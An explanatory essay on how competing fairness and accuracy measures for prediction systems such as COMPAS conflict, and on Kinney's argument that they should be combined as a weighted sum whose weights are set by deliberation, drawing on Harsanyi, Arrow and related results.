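# Setting the weights of competing fairness and accuracy measures by deliberation

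## Why can a prediction system not satisfy every measure of fairness and accuracy at once?

A prediction system takes facts about a person and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. Banks, hospitals and courts use such systems, and people judge them by two broad standards, accuracy and fairness. Accuracy is how close the predictions come to what happens. Fairness here means how evenly the predictions and mistakes fall on different groups, such as racial groups. Neither standard has a single agreed formula. There are many formulas, called measures, and each gives a system a number for one kind of accuracy or fairness.

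Measures of fairness and accuracy conflict, so whoever builds or chooses a system has to decide, openly or not, how much each one counts. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argued that theory can establish that the overall judgement should be a weighted sum of the measures, but that the weights are best set by people deliberating on their own and with each other. The usual example of the conflict is a risk score from Florida.

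### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of re-offending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of the tool. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores of 5 to 10 as higher risk.

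| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not re-offend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Re-offended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Re-offended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of the group who re-offended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-re-offenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of re-offenders rated low | 28% | 48% |
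| Share of those rated higher risk who re-offended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on errors in the risk ratings. Black defendants who did not re-offend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk, while white re-offenders were far more likely than black re-offenders to be rated low risk.

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, rejected the charge. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, a base rate being the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. The company pointed instead to the bottom row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating was followed by re-offending about as often in one group as in the other. Other researchers checked each score separately and found that it meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017),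 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings on ProPublica's own data. She also confirmed the gap in error rates and found that it persisted when she raised the cutoff from 4 to 7, as some of ProPublica's critics wanted.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a data-processing mistake that raised the overall two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and the bottom row of the table are therefore too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The two sides mostly disagreed about which row of the table measures bias.

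### Measures of fairness

In the rows, Y is 1 if the outcome being predicted occurs and 0 if it does not, Ŷ is the system's yes-or-no prediction, S is the score the prediction is based on, and a and b are two groups. P(A ∣ B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds.

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=0) | Of those for whom the outcome does not occur, the share the system flags |
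| False negative rate (FNR) | P(Ŷ=0 ∣ Y=1) | Of those for whom it does occur, the share the system misses |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1) | Of those the system flags, the share for whom the outcome occurs |
| Calibration | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, a) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, b) for every s | Each score means the same risk in both groups |
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ b) | The system flags the same share of each group |
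| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, b), with 1 as the favourable outcome | Those who merit the good decision get it equally often in both groups |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, b) for y=1 and y=0 | Both error rates are equal across groups |

FPR, FNR and PPV each describe a single group. Comparing them between groups gives measures of fairness, such as the negative of the gap's size, for which 0 is the best possible score. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS scores about −0.21 for equality of false positive rates and −0.04 for equality of PPV, or predictive parity. Predictive parity resembles calibration, but Chouldechova warns that a calibrated score can fail it at a given cutoff. If a larger share of one group's flagged members score 9 or 10, that group's flagged members will re-offend more often on average, even though people with the same score re-offend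 at the same rate in both groups.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. In its running example, Y=1 means that a person repays a loan and Ŷ=1 means that they receive one, so equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. With a crime score, a low rating is the favourable outcome, so equal opportunity requires that people who will not re-offend have the same chance of a low rating in either group. This means that ProPublica's false positive rate is equal across groups. Kinney's calculation on the COMPAS data follows the loan convention, in which 1 is the favourable outcome, so his "false negative" is ProPublica's "false positive".

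There is a decent argument for each of these conditions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, one score could mean different risks in different groups, which would give a judge an incentive to read it differently according to the defendant's group. Equal error rates matter because being flagged has consequences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. Among people who do not re-offend, the average difference between the groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With COMPAS's gap and an extra twelve months, black defendants who do not re-offend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who do not. Demographic parity is harder to defend for crime scores, and Chouldechova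 sets it aside there, though she thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. Hardt and colleagues criticize it even for loans, because a bank could satisfy it by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each.

### Measures of accuracy

The plainest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of yes-or-no predictions that come true. It ignores how sure the system was. Many systems produce probabilities, and a scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against what then happened. Two are standard:

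The Brier score is −Σ (pⱼ − oⱼ)², where pⱼ is the probability given to outcome j, and oⱼ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others.

Logarithmic score = ln(p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

The Brier and logarithmic scores both have a maximum of 0. A forecast of 80% for an event that then happens scores −0.08 on the Brier score and −0.22 on the logarithmic score. If the event does not happen, the forecast scores −1.28 and −1.61.

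A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes 70%. Her expected Brier score is −0.42 if she reports 70% and −0.60 if she rounds up to certainty. Her expected hit rate is the same either way, because both reports count as "yes". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore class the hit rate as proper but not strictly proper. They also show that every bounded, strictly convex function (roughly, a curve that bends upwards throughout) generates a strictly proper rule. There are infinitely many such functions, so there are infinitely many strictly proper measures of accuracy.

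Even before fairness is considered, two accuracy measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system gives the correct outcome a probability of 100% in 999 cases and 0% in one, while another gives each of two outcomes 50% every time. The first system has the better average Brier score, −0.002 against −0.5, where higher is better. But it has the worse average logarithmic score, because giving probability zero to something that happens scores minus infinity, and one such case makes the average minus infinity too.

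### Where the fairness measures collide

Chouldechova's result is a piece of bookkeeping. With p for a group's base rate, the quantities already defined obey

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

In a group of N people, pN will re-offend, and the system correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1−PPV)/PPV wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1−p)N people who do not re-offend gives the false positive rate (FPR). This result does not depend on how the system works, so if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ.

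If two groups of 1,000 people have re-offending rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both, its false positive rates differ between the groups. In the group with the higher rate, the system correctly flags 350 of the 500 re-offenders and wrongly flags about 233 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of about 0.47. In the other group, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 re-offenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 0.20.

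Closing the gap between false positive rates of 0.47 and 0.20 requires giving up something else. If PPV stays at 0.6, the false positive rate in the higher group can fall to 0.20 only if the false negative rate there rises to 0.7, so the system misses 350 re-offenders instead of 150. Alternatively, both groups can have a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.3, but then flagged people have a 78% chance of re-offending in one group and a 60% chance in the other. Northpointe considered this kind of difference the real test of bias.

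The COMPAS figures necessarily fit the identity, and they show how much base rates affect the false positive rate. If white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores, without any cutoff. They ask for calibration in a strong form, where 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3 do re-offend. They also ask that re-offenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-re-offenders do too. Call those two averages y and x. Strong calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

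p = p·y + (1−p)·x

must hold in each group, with the same x and y. For two different values of p that is possible only if y=1 and x=0, which means that every re-offender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

A system can meet all the conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If base rates are equal, it could meet them simply by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but those scores would be of no use to anyone. For yes-or-no flags, Chouldechova's identity leaves a little more room, since a rule that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses people. Accepting approximate fairness does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can come close to all the conditions only if the data come close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates. The theorem applies to human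 judges as well as software.

Later researchers have looked for ways around the result. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the theorem's three authors, describes several. In one, the system passes some cases to a person. It can meet every condition on the cases it keeps if those cases have equal base rates in the two groups. Finding such a set may be difficult, according to the survey, and the person still has to decide the remaining cases.

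### Why a fairness constraint cannot improve the best accuracy score

Even perfect predictions can violate some measures of fairness. If 70% of one group and 50% of another would repay a loan, a bank with perfect foresight would lend to exactly those people. Its decisions would satisfy equalized odds but, as Hardt and colleagues note, violate demographic parity. To achieve parity, the bank would have to refuse someone who would repay or lend to someone who would not.

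A designer picks the available system that scores highest on some accuracy measure. A fairness constraint removes some systems from the list, so the best remaining system can at most match the best on the full list. The constraint does not reduce accuracy if a top-scoring system already satisfies it. This happens when prediction is perfect and the constraint is equalized odds. It also happens when the two groups are statistically alike, because the best rule for one group is then the best for the other and errs equally often in both.

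Satisfying a fairness measure often makes a system do worse on its other objectives. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines this loss in decisions about release before trial. Its objective counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracts a fixed amount, c, for each person detained. Without fairness constraints, the best rule detains everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least c, regardless of race. To achieve demographic parity or equal false positive rates with the least loss, a court generally needs a separate threshold for each group, say 20% for black defendants and 10% for white ones. It would then release a black defendant with a risk of 18% and detain a white defendant with a risk of 12%, and so prevent less violent crime than it could by detaining the same number of people under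 a single threshold. In the Broward County data, the loss could be large.

Making a system fairer does not always make it less accurate. The trade-off applies to a system that already does as well as possible on the measure the designer is optimising. A system already in use may fall well short of that, and then a change can make it both fairer and more accurate. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite studies that found such improvements.

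### The trade-off frontier

A chart can show each available system as a dot, with accuracy along the bottom and fairness up the side, each according to one chosen measure. Many dots have another dot above and to their right, which is better on both measures, so nobody who cares about the two measures has a reason to choose them. The remaining dots form the upper right-hand edge, called the trade-off frontier. For each system on the frontier, any available alternative that does better on one measure does worse on the other. If the most accurate system is also the fairest, the frontier is a single point. Otherwise it slopes downwards to the right, and moving along it means giving up some accuracy for fairness or some fairness for accuracy. The same idea applies to more than two measures, but the edge becomes a surface.

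Liang and colleagues study a version in which accuracy means low error in each of two groups and fairness means a small gap between those errors. The shape of their frontier depends on the information the system has. Suppose a hospital's tool misdiagnoses 10% of one group and 50% of another, and a proposed replacement would misdiagnose 20% and 52%. The replacement narrows the gap from 40 points to 32 but raises the error in both groups. If each group has a lower error than the other under the rule that is best for it, some other available system is at least as good as the replacement, however much the designer values fairness. But if the information favours one group throughout, for example because hospitals keep better records on richer patients, the replacement may lie on the frontier, and a designer who cares enough about the gap would choose it.

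Fixing a fairness condition as a rule and optimising everything else, in order to avoid choosing between measures, can lead to bad policies. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) examined admissions at a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. They proved that several popular fairness conditions, when strictly enforced, almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another available to the college. They would rather the college consider the trade-off directly.

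A designer who accepts the trade-off between fairness and accuracy must still choose a point on the frontier. Liang and colleagues' frontier accommodates designers who minimise total error, those who minimise the error of the worse-off group, and those who care only about the gap in error between groups. These three will often pick different systems from the same data. The mathematics rules out systems that nobody should want, but it does not determine how much each measure should count.

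## Can theory settle how the measures should be combined?

Someone choosing a point on the trade-off frontier needs a way to combine a system's scores on all the measures into one overall value. Kinney argues for a weighted sum, or linear combination, by adapting a theorem about groups of people, with measures in place of the people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that under a few conditions a society's ranking of its options must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

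### Kinney's argument

Each measure gets a utility function, which gives the value of each possible score, considered apart from the other measures. Kinney then imagines one agent per measure, who cares only about that measure. The agent for the Brier score, for instance, would accept any amount of unfairness for a slightly better Brier score.

A designer rarely knows exactly how a system will score once it is in use, so Kinney has the agents compare lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible results, each with a probability, and each result is a complete list of scores. Each agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its results, weighted by probability. Kinney assumes that the overall judgement works the same way, so that every list of scores has an overall value and the designer prefers the lottery with the higher expected overall value.

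One condition, which Kinney labels D, links the overall judgement to the agents. If every single-measure agent is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall judgement must be indifferent too. Economists call this rule Pareto indifference. From D, Kinney derives

Overall value = α + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the scores on n measures, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and α is a constant that makes no difference to any comparison.

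Kinney applies the formula to the COMPAS data. With the utility functions he picks for illustration, COMPAS gets 2.18 for its Brier score, 1.35 for its logarithmic score and 6.90 for equal opportunity. If each is weighted one third, its overall value is about 3.5. Kinney warns against reading much into such a number by itself. It is useful for comparing COMPAS with another system, or with itself on different data, as long as the weights and utility functions stay the same.

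### Why D forces a weighted sum

Suppose a court must buy a risk tool from one of two vendors and cares about one measure of accuracy and one of fairness. Each tool's score on each measure will turn out either good, with a utility of 1, or bad, with a utility of 0.

| | 50% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's tool | Good on both measures | Bad on both measures |
| Vendor B's tool | Good on accuracy, bad on fairness | Bad on accuracy, good on fairness |

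The accuracy agent and the fairness agent each have an even chance of a good score from either vendor, so both are indifferent. D therefore requires the court to be indifferent too. It will be if it uses a weighted sum, because each vendor's tool then has an expected value of half the sum of the two weights (plus the constant). But suppose the court multiplies the two utilities because it thinks a tool is worth something only if it is both accurate and fair. Vendor A's tool then has an expected value of 0.5 and vendor B's has 0, so the court prefers vendor A, which violates D.

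The general proof shows that every rule other than a weighted sum fails on some pair of lotteries like this one. Kinney follows a version by the economist Kim Border. If overall value is not a constant plus a weighted sum of the utilities, it is possible to assign positive and negative numbers to lists of scores so that three things hold:

- The numbers add up to 0.
- For each measure, multiplying its utilities by the numbers and adding the results gives 0.
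- Doing the same with overall value gives 1.

For the court that multiplies, the numbers are +1 for each of vendor A's two results and −1 for each of vendor B's. Because the positive and negative numbers balance, they can be rescaled into the probabilities of two lotteries, one giving each of A's results a probability of 1/2 and the other doing the same for B's. Every single-measure agent is indifferent between these lotteries, but the overall judgement is not, which violates D.

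This argument depends on the uncertainty about scores. When the court knows every tool's scores in advance, D requires only that it treat two tools with identical scores as equally good. Multiplication and almost any other rule meet that requirement.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, or even their sign. A judgement that subtracts the utility of fairness from the utility of accuracy satisfies D, although it treats every gain in fairness as a loss. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's original theorem also leaves the size of the weights undetermined. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, worked out what stronger conditions add.

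| Condition | What it requires of the overall judgement | Possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference (D) | Indifference whenever every agent is indifferent | Positive, zero or negative |
| Pareto weak preference | To rate a lottery at least as good as another whenever every agent does | Positive or zero |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and to prefer it outright if at least one agent does | Positive |

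In his COMPAS example, Kinney stipulates that the weights are positive and add up to one. Strong Pareto would justify making them positive, and it is hard to object to here, since someone who wants both accuracy and fairness has no reason to reject an improvement in one that doesn't worsen the other.

Even then, different sets of weights can express the same judgement, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no comparison. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato gives a condition under which no other change to the weights preserves every comparison. For each measure, there must be two lotteries between which only that measure's agent has a preference. Kinney's set-up meets this condition because it allows every combination of scores. Two measures that always had the same utility would fail it. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on them would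 produce the same rankings as 0.3 and 0.3, so people would have no reason to argue over how to divide the weight between them.

Condition D is too weak to support Kinney's description of it as a minimal form of egalitarianism, which gives every interest equal consideration. Weights of 99 and 1 satisfy it, and so does a judgement that ignores every measure but one. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) gets equal weights by adding an anonymity axiom, by which swapping the agents' utilities leaves the overall judgement unchanged. Adopting that axiom would fix the weights, which Kinney wants to leave to deliberation.

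A more modest reading of D is that only what the chosen measures capture matters to the overall judgement. A court that also cares about price would reject D for a list of only accuracy and fairness measures, because two tools can have the same scores but different prices. It could fix this by adding price to the list.

### Judging by final outcomes

D applies to lotteries before anyone knows how they will turn out. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that judging in advance can be a mistake when people's welfare is at stake. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second preserves full sight for one child (utility 1) and leaves the other severely impaired (utility 0.65),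 and each child is equally likely to keep full sight.

The risky medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825. But Teresa gives extra importance to whoever ends up worse off. She knows that if she could see the future, she would choose the safe medicine, whichever child was going to be worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

They use the case against a principle about what everyone prefers, but with a small change it counts against D. If the safe medicine gave each child 0.825, each child's expected utility would be the same with either medicine, so D would require Teresa to be indifferent. But she would still have her reason to choose the safe one.

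Kinney accepts the argument for real people, because a benefit to Adam does not compensate Bill, but he denies that it applies to measures. The single-measure agents are imaginary, and a system that does badly on the logarithmic score and well on the Brier score has not harmed one person to benefit another. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve limit their own argument similarly. If only Adam's sight were at stake, Teresa would prefer the risky medicine in one future and the safe one in the other, so asking what she would choose with full information would not help her decide.

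Kinney's reply is convincing for two measures of accuracy, but less so when the measures describe how a system treats particular groups. Liang and colleagues' frontier, for example, is built on the error in each of two groups. An agent who cares only about errors in one group comes close to representing the people in it. If the court picks a tool that is certain to serve one group badly, the people in that group lose out, not just an imaginary agent.

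If D holds only approximately, overall value must still be approximately a weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves this for approximate Pareto indifference. A critic who wants to protect the worst-served group therefore has to allow large departures from D.

### Can a weaker condition than D avoid the result?

Kinney seems to concede too much when he says, citing a 1993 result by the economist John Weymark, that the weighted sum would not follow if he replaced D with a condition called weak Pareto. Under weak Pareto, the overall judgement must rank one lottery above another whenever every agent strictly prefers the first.

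De Meyer and Mongin give an example in which weak Pareto does allow other forms. Two agents have exactly opposed interests, so they never prefer the same thing and weak Pareto never applies. The overall judgement can then follow something that neither of them cares about. De Meyer and Mongin also prove that if the agents agree about even one pair of options, weak Pareto leads to a weighted sum with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Kinney's agents do agree about some pairs, since one list of scores can be better than another on every measure. Weymark (1995), in *Further remarks on Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle*, also proved versions of Harsanyi's theorem that use weak Pareto.

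The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a short argument that the two conditions are equivalent here. Suppose every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, but the first ranks higher in the overall judgement. A very slight improvement to the second that every agent likes would make every agent strictly prefer it. If the improvement is small enough, the first still ranks higher in the overall judgement, which violates weak Pareto.

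The court that multiplies utilities has this problem. Suppose vendor B improves its tool so that it has a 2% chance of being good on both measures, a 49% chance of being good only on accuracy and a 49% chance of being good only on fairness. Each measure now has a 51% chance of a good score from vendor B and a 50% chance from vendor A, so both agents prefer vendor B. The court still prefers vendor A, because the expected product of the utilities is 0.5 for vendor A and 0.02 for vendor B.

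The court is not obviously being unreasonable, because it wants a tool that is both accurate and fair, and each agent cares about only one of those. Overruling the unanimous preference of a real group needs a strong justification, but overruling two imaginary agents who each ignore half of what the court values needs much less. Kinney's point that the agents are not real people helps him against Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, but it also weakens the case for deferring to the agents when they agree.

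### Must the overall judgement maximise expected utility?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise of Harsanyi's. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) presents Diamond's example as a choice between giving a prize to Ann and tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Someone who maximises expected utility and is indifferent between Ann winning and Bob winning must also be indifferent between giving Ann the prize and tossing the coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Bob a chance.

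One reply, which Fleurbaey credits to the philosopher John Broome, is that losing after a fair toss is better than losing without one, and the example's outcomes omit this difference. Once the utilities include it, expected utility favours the toss. Diamond's objection mostly does not apply to measures, because a measure such as the Brier score is not owed a fair chance. It does apply if the toss decides which group of people will bear the higher error rate.

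Defenders of risk aversion object more generally that a rational person may dislike risk in itself, and may care about the worst results of a gamble more than their probabilities warrant. If accuracy and fairness have equal weights, vendor B's tool is certain to have one good score, while vendor A's will have two or none. A cautious court might prefer vendor B for that reason alone, but Kinney's premises rule this out. They allow the court to be cautious about each measure separately, through the shape of that measure's utility function, but not about the total.

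Kinney builds this premise into his definition of the overall judgement and does not argue for it. Fleurbaey offers some support for it, because he reaches a related conclusion from weaker assumptions. His main assumption is dominance, which means that an option is better than another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. He also assumes that if everyone will end up equally well off whatever happens, the judgement should follow their shared expected utility, and that a certain gain for everyone is an improvement. From these assumptions he proves that a prospect is better if it gives a higher expected value for a particular function of the final outcomes. However, that function need not be a weighted sum, and a committed defender of risk aversion would reject the assumption about equal outcomes.

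### Other ways to combine the measures

People often propose rules that are not weighted sums, such as putting fairness first or refusing any system below a minimum standard. The table shows what several of these rules imply for the two original vendors and which of Kinney's premises each rule violates.

| Rule | Vendor it favours | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Neither | None |
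| Strict priority: compare expected utility on fairness, and use accuracy only to break ties | Neither | Continuity, a part of expected utility theory |
| Fairness floor: a tool below the floor is worthless, and accuracy decides between the rest | A | D |
| Worst score in each outcome: take the lower of the two utilities in each result, then average | A | D |
| Worst expected utility: average each measure's utility first, then take the lower figure | Neither | Independence, a part of expected utility theory |

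Continuity means, roughly, that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the one in the middle. Strict priority violates this condition. Suppose tools X and Y are equally fair, X is more accurate than Y, and tool Z is fairer than both. A gamble that gives Y almost certainly and Z with a chance of one in a billion has a slightly higher expected utility for fairness than X does, so it ranks above X, however inaccurate Y is. With no chance of Z, X ranks higher. No probability of Z makes the gamble and X equally good. A person who believes that fairness always comes first can accept this violation, but also has to accept choosing the gamble over X for a one-in-a-billion chance of Z.

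A weighted sum can match a fairness floor as closely as one likes in choosing among tools, provided the scores are known, at least one tool clears the floor, and there is a limit to how much utility accuracy can provide. To do this, the fairness utility function needs a drop at the floor that is too large for any gain in accuracy to make up. The two rules differ when the scores are uncertain, because the weighted sum allows a small chance of falling below the floor in return for enough accuracy.

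Fleurbaey describes a dilemma about people's well-being that also applies to rules that protect the worst score. By Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants to favour the worse off must give up either Pareto or expected utility. Giving up expected utility leads to choices that are hard to defend. Suppose a third vendor offers a tool that is certain to have a utility of 0.4 on both measures. A court that ranks tools by their worst expected utility would prefer vendor B's tool, which has an expected utility of 0.5 on each. Yet vendor B's tool is certain to turn out with a utility of 0 on one measure, and once that happened the court would rank it below the third vendor's. Fleurbaey raises the same objection using a change in the climate that is certain to produce a much worse distribution of well-being but leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged, because nobody knows who will lose.

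His own solution gives up Pareto in some cases. For each outcome, he finds the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. Applied to measures, this method would penalise uneven scores and agree with D whenever the utilities are equal in every outcome. Like any rule about the worst score, it requires a common scale for judging whether a fairness score is worse than an accuracy score.

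Kinney can accommodate rules that depend on several scores at once. He assumes that each utility function depends on a single measure, but only for ease of exposition, and his theorem still holds if some depend on combinations. The court that multiplies scores could add a third agent, who cares only about tools being accurate and fair together. That agent prefers vendor A, so the agents are no longer all indifferent, and D no longer requires the court to be indifferent.

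This makes the theorem more flexible, but it then rules out much less. If a rule can itself be one of the utility functions, with a weight of 1, then any rule that gives each list of scores a number and compares lotteries by expected value is a weighted sum. So the theorem rules out multiplying the scores or protecting the worst one only for someone who has already decided that no combination of scores matters in its own right. Kinney thinks the weights and utility functions should be open to debate and the linear form should not. But whether accuracy and fairness matter separately or together is also a question about values, and deliberation has to settle it before the theorem can do much to restrict the form.

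### When the measures only rank the systems

A weighted sum requires utilities, which register how much better one score is than another. It might seem safer to use only the order in which each measure ranks the systems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that shows the difficulty with this. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to benchmarks that score AI models on several measures. With at least three models and two measures, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

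- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every measure ranks one model above another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The combined order of two models depends only on how the measures order those two.

Majority voting among the measures fails the first condition. Gordienko and colleagues examined HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests 23 language models, all now old, on 57 subjects. Three of the models ranked as follows on formal logic.

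| | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so there is no overall winner. The researchers searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. None of these measures concerns fairness, but the same pattern can arise with any three measures.

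Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but fails the last condition. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, the least accurate model on the list. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus by one place on speed and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. This helped put GPT-3.5 ahead overall, although neither model's scores had changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

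Arrow's result assumes that the measures could rank the models in any order, but the rankings from real measures are often more orderly. Suppose the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that 1,426 had this structure in every subject.

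A consistent majority can still be a poor guide to how much the measures matter. Voting gives each measure one vote, so adding a second measure of accuracy gives accuracy an extra vote, whether or not anyone thinks it deserves more weight. Voting also ignores the size of the differences. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with the economist David Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer an option that gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but under that option the fifth child dies of an illness that the alternative would cure. Four accuracy measures could similarly outvote a fairness measure when the gains in accuracy are tiny and the loss in fairness is large.

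Utilities capture the size of such differences but do not by themselves provide a general rule for combining them. Peitler and Schlag prove that an impossibility like Arrow's remains even if every agent maximises expected utility. No rule can at once treat the agents alike, satisfy strong Pareto, maximise expected utility overall, ignore the agents' preferences about unavailable options, and rank two options the same way whatever else is available. Kinney avoids this result because his theorem is about one person with given utility functions. It does not include a general procedure for deriving weights from utility functions.

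Anyone who wants such a procedure has to relax one of the conditions. Peitler and Schlag offer two versions. Both rescale each agent's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then add them with equal weights. If the worst and best are taken from the available options, adding a system to the shortlist can reverse the order of two others. If they are taken from all possible options, someone has to decide which systems are possible, and that decision affects how much each measure influences the ranking.

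## What does a weight on a measure mean?

A weight multiplies a utility, so its effect depends on the scale of that utility. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models that predict who will repay a loan. Model A has an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.15 between two groups' error rates. Model B has an accuracy of 0.66 and a gap of 0.03. The bank gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and fairness a weight of 0.2. It uses accuracy itself as the utility of accuracy, but it still has to turn the gap into a utility for fairness. It could use 1 minus the gap, or it could use 1 minus gap/0.2, which falls from 1 for no gap to 0 for a gap of 0.2. The bank might choose 0.2 because it would never consider a wider gap.

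| | Accuracy | Gap | Fairness as 1 − gap | Overall value | Fairness as 1 − gap/0.2 | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 | **0.730** | 0.25 | 0.610 |
| Model B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.722 | 0.85 | **0.698** |

The weights are the same in both calculations, but A scores higher in the first and B scores higher in the second. On the first scale, A leads by 0.04 on accuracy and B leads by 0.12 on fairness, so A wins only if accuracy's weight is above 0.75. On the second scale, B leads by 0.60 on fairness, so A wins only if accuracy's weight is above about 0.94.

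### Exchange rates

The models are the same on either scale. Choosing B over A means giving up 4 points of accuracy (0.01 each) to narrow the gap by 12 points, or one point of accuracy for every three points of gap. Someone who considers that an even trade would have a weight of 0.75 on the first scale and 0.94 on the second.

This is an exchange rate, which decision analysts call a value trade-off. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines it as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. It can be calculated from the weights and utilities:

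Points of gap worth one point of accuracy = (accuracy's weight × utility of one point of accuracy) ÷ (fairness's weight × utility of one point of gap)

With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on the gap, the gap must narrow by at least 4 points on the first scale, or 0.8 points on the second, to justify losing one point of accuracy. A bank that requires at least four points should reject B, which narrows the gap by only three for each point of accuracy lost. To express the same requirement on the second scale, the bank would have to raise accuracy's weight to about 0.95.

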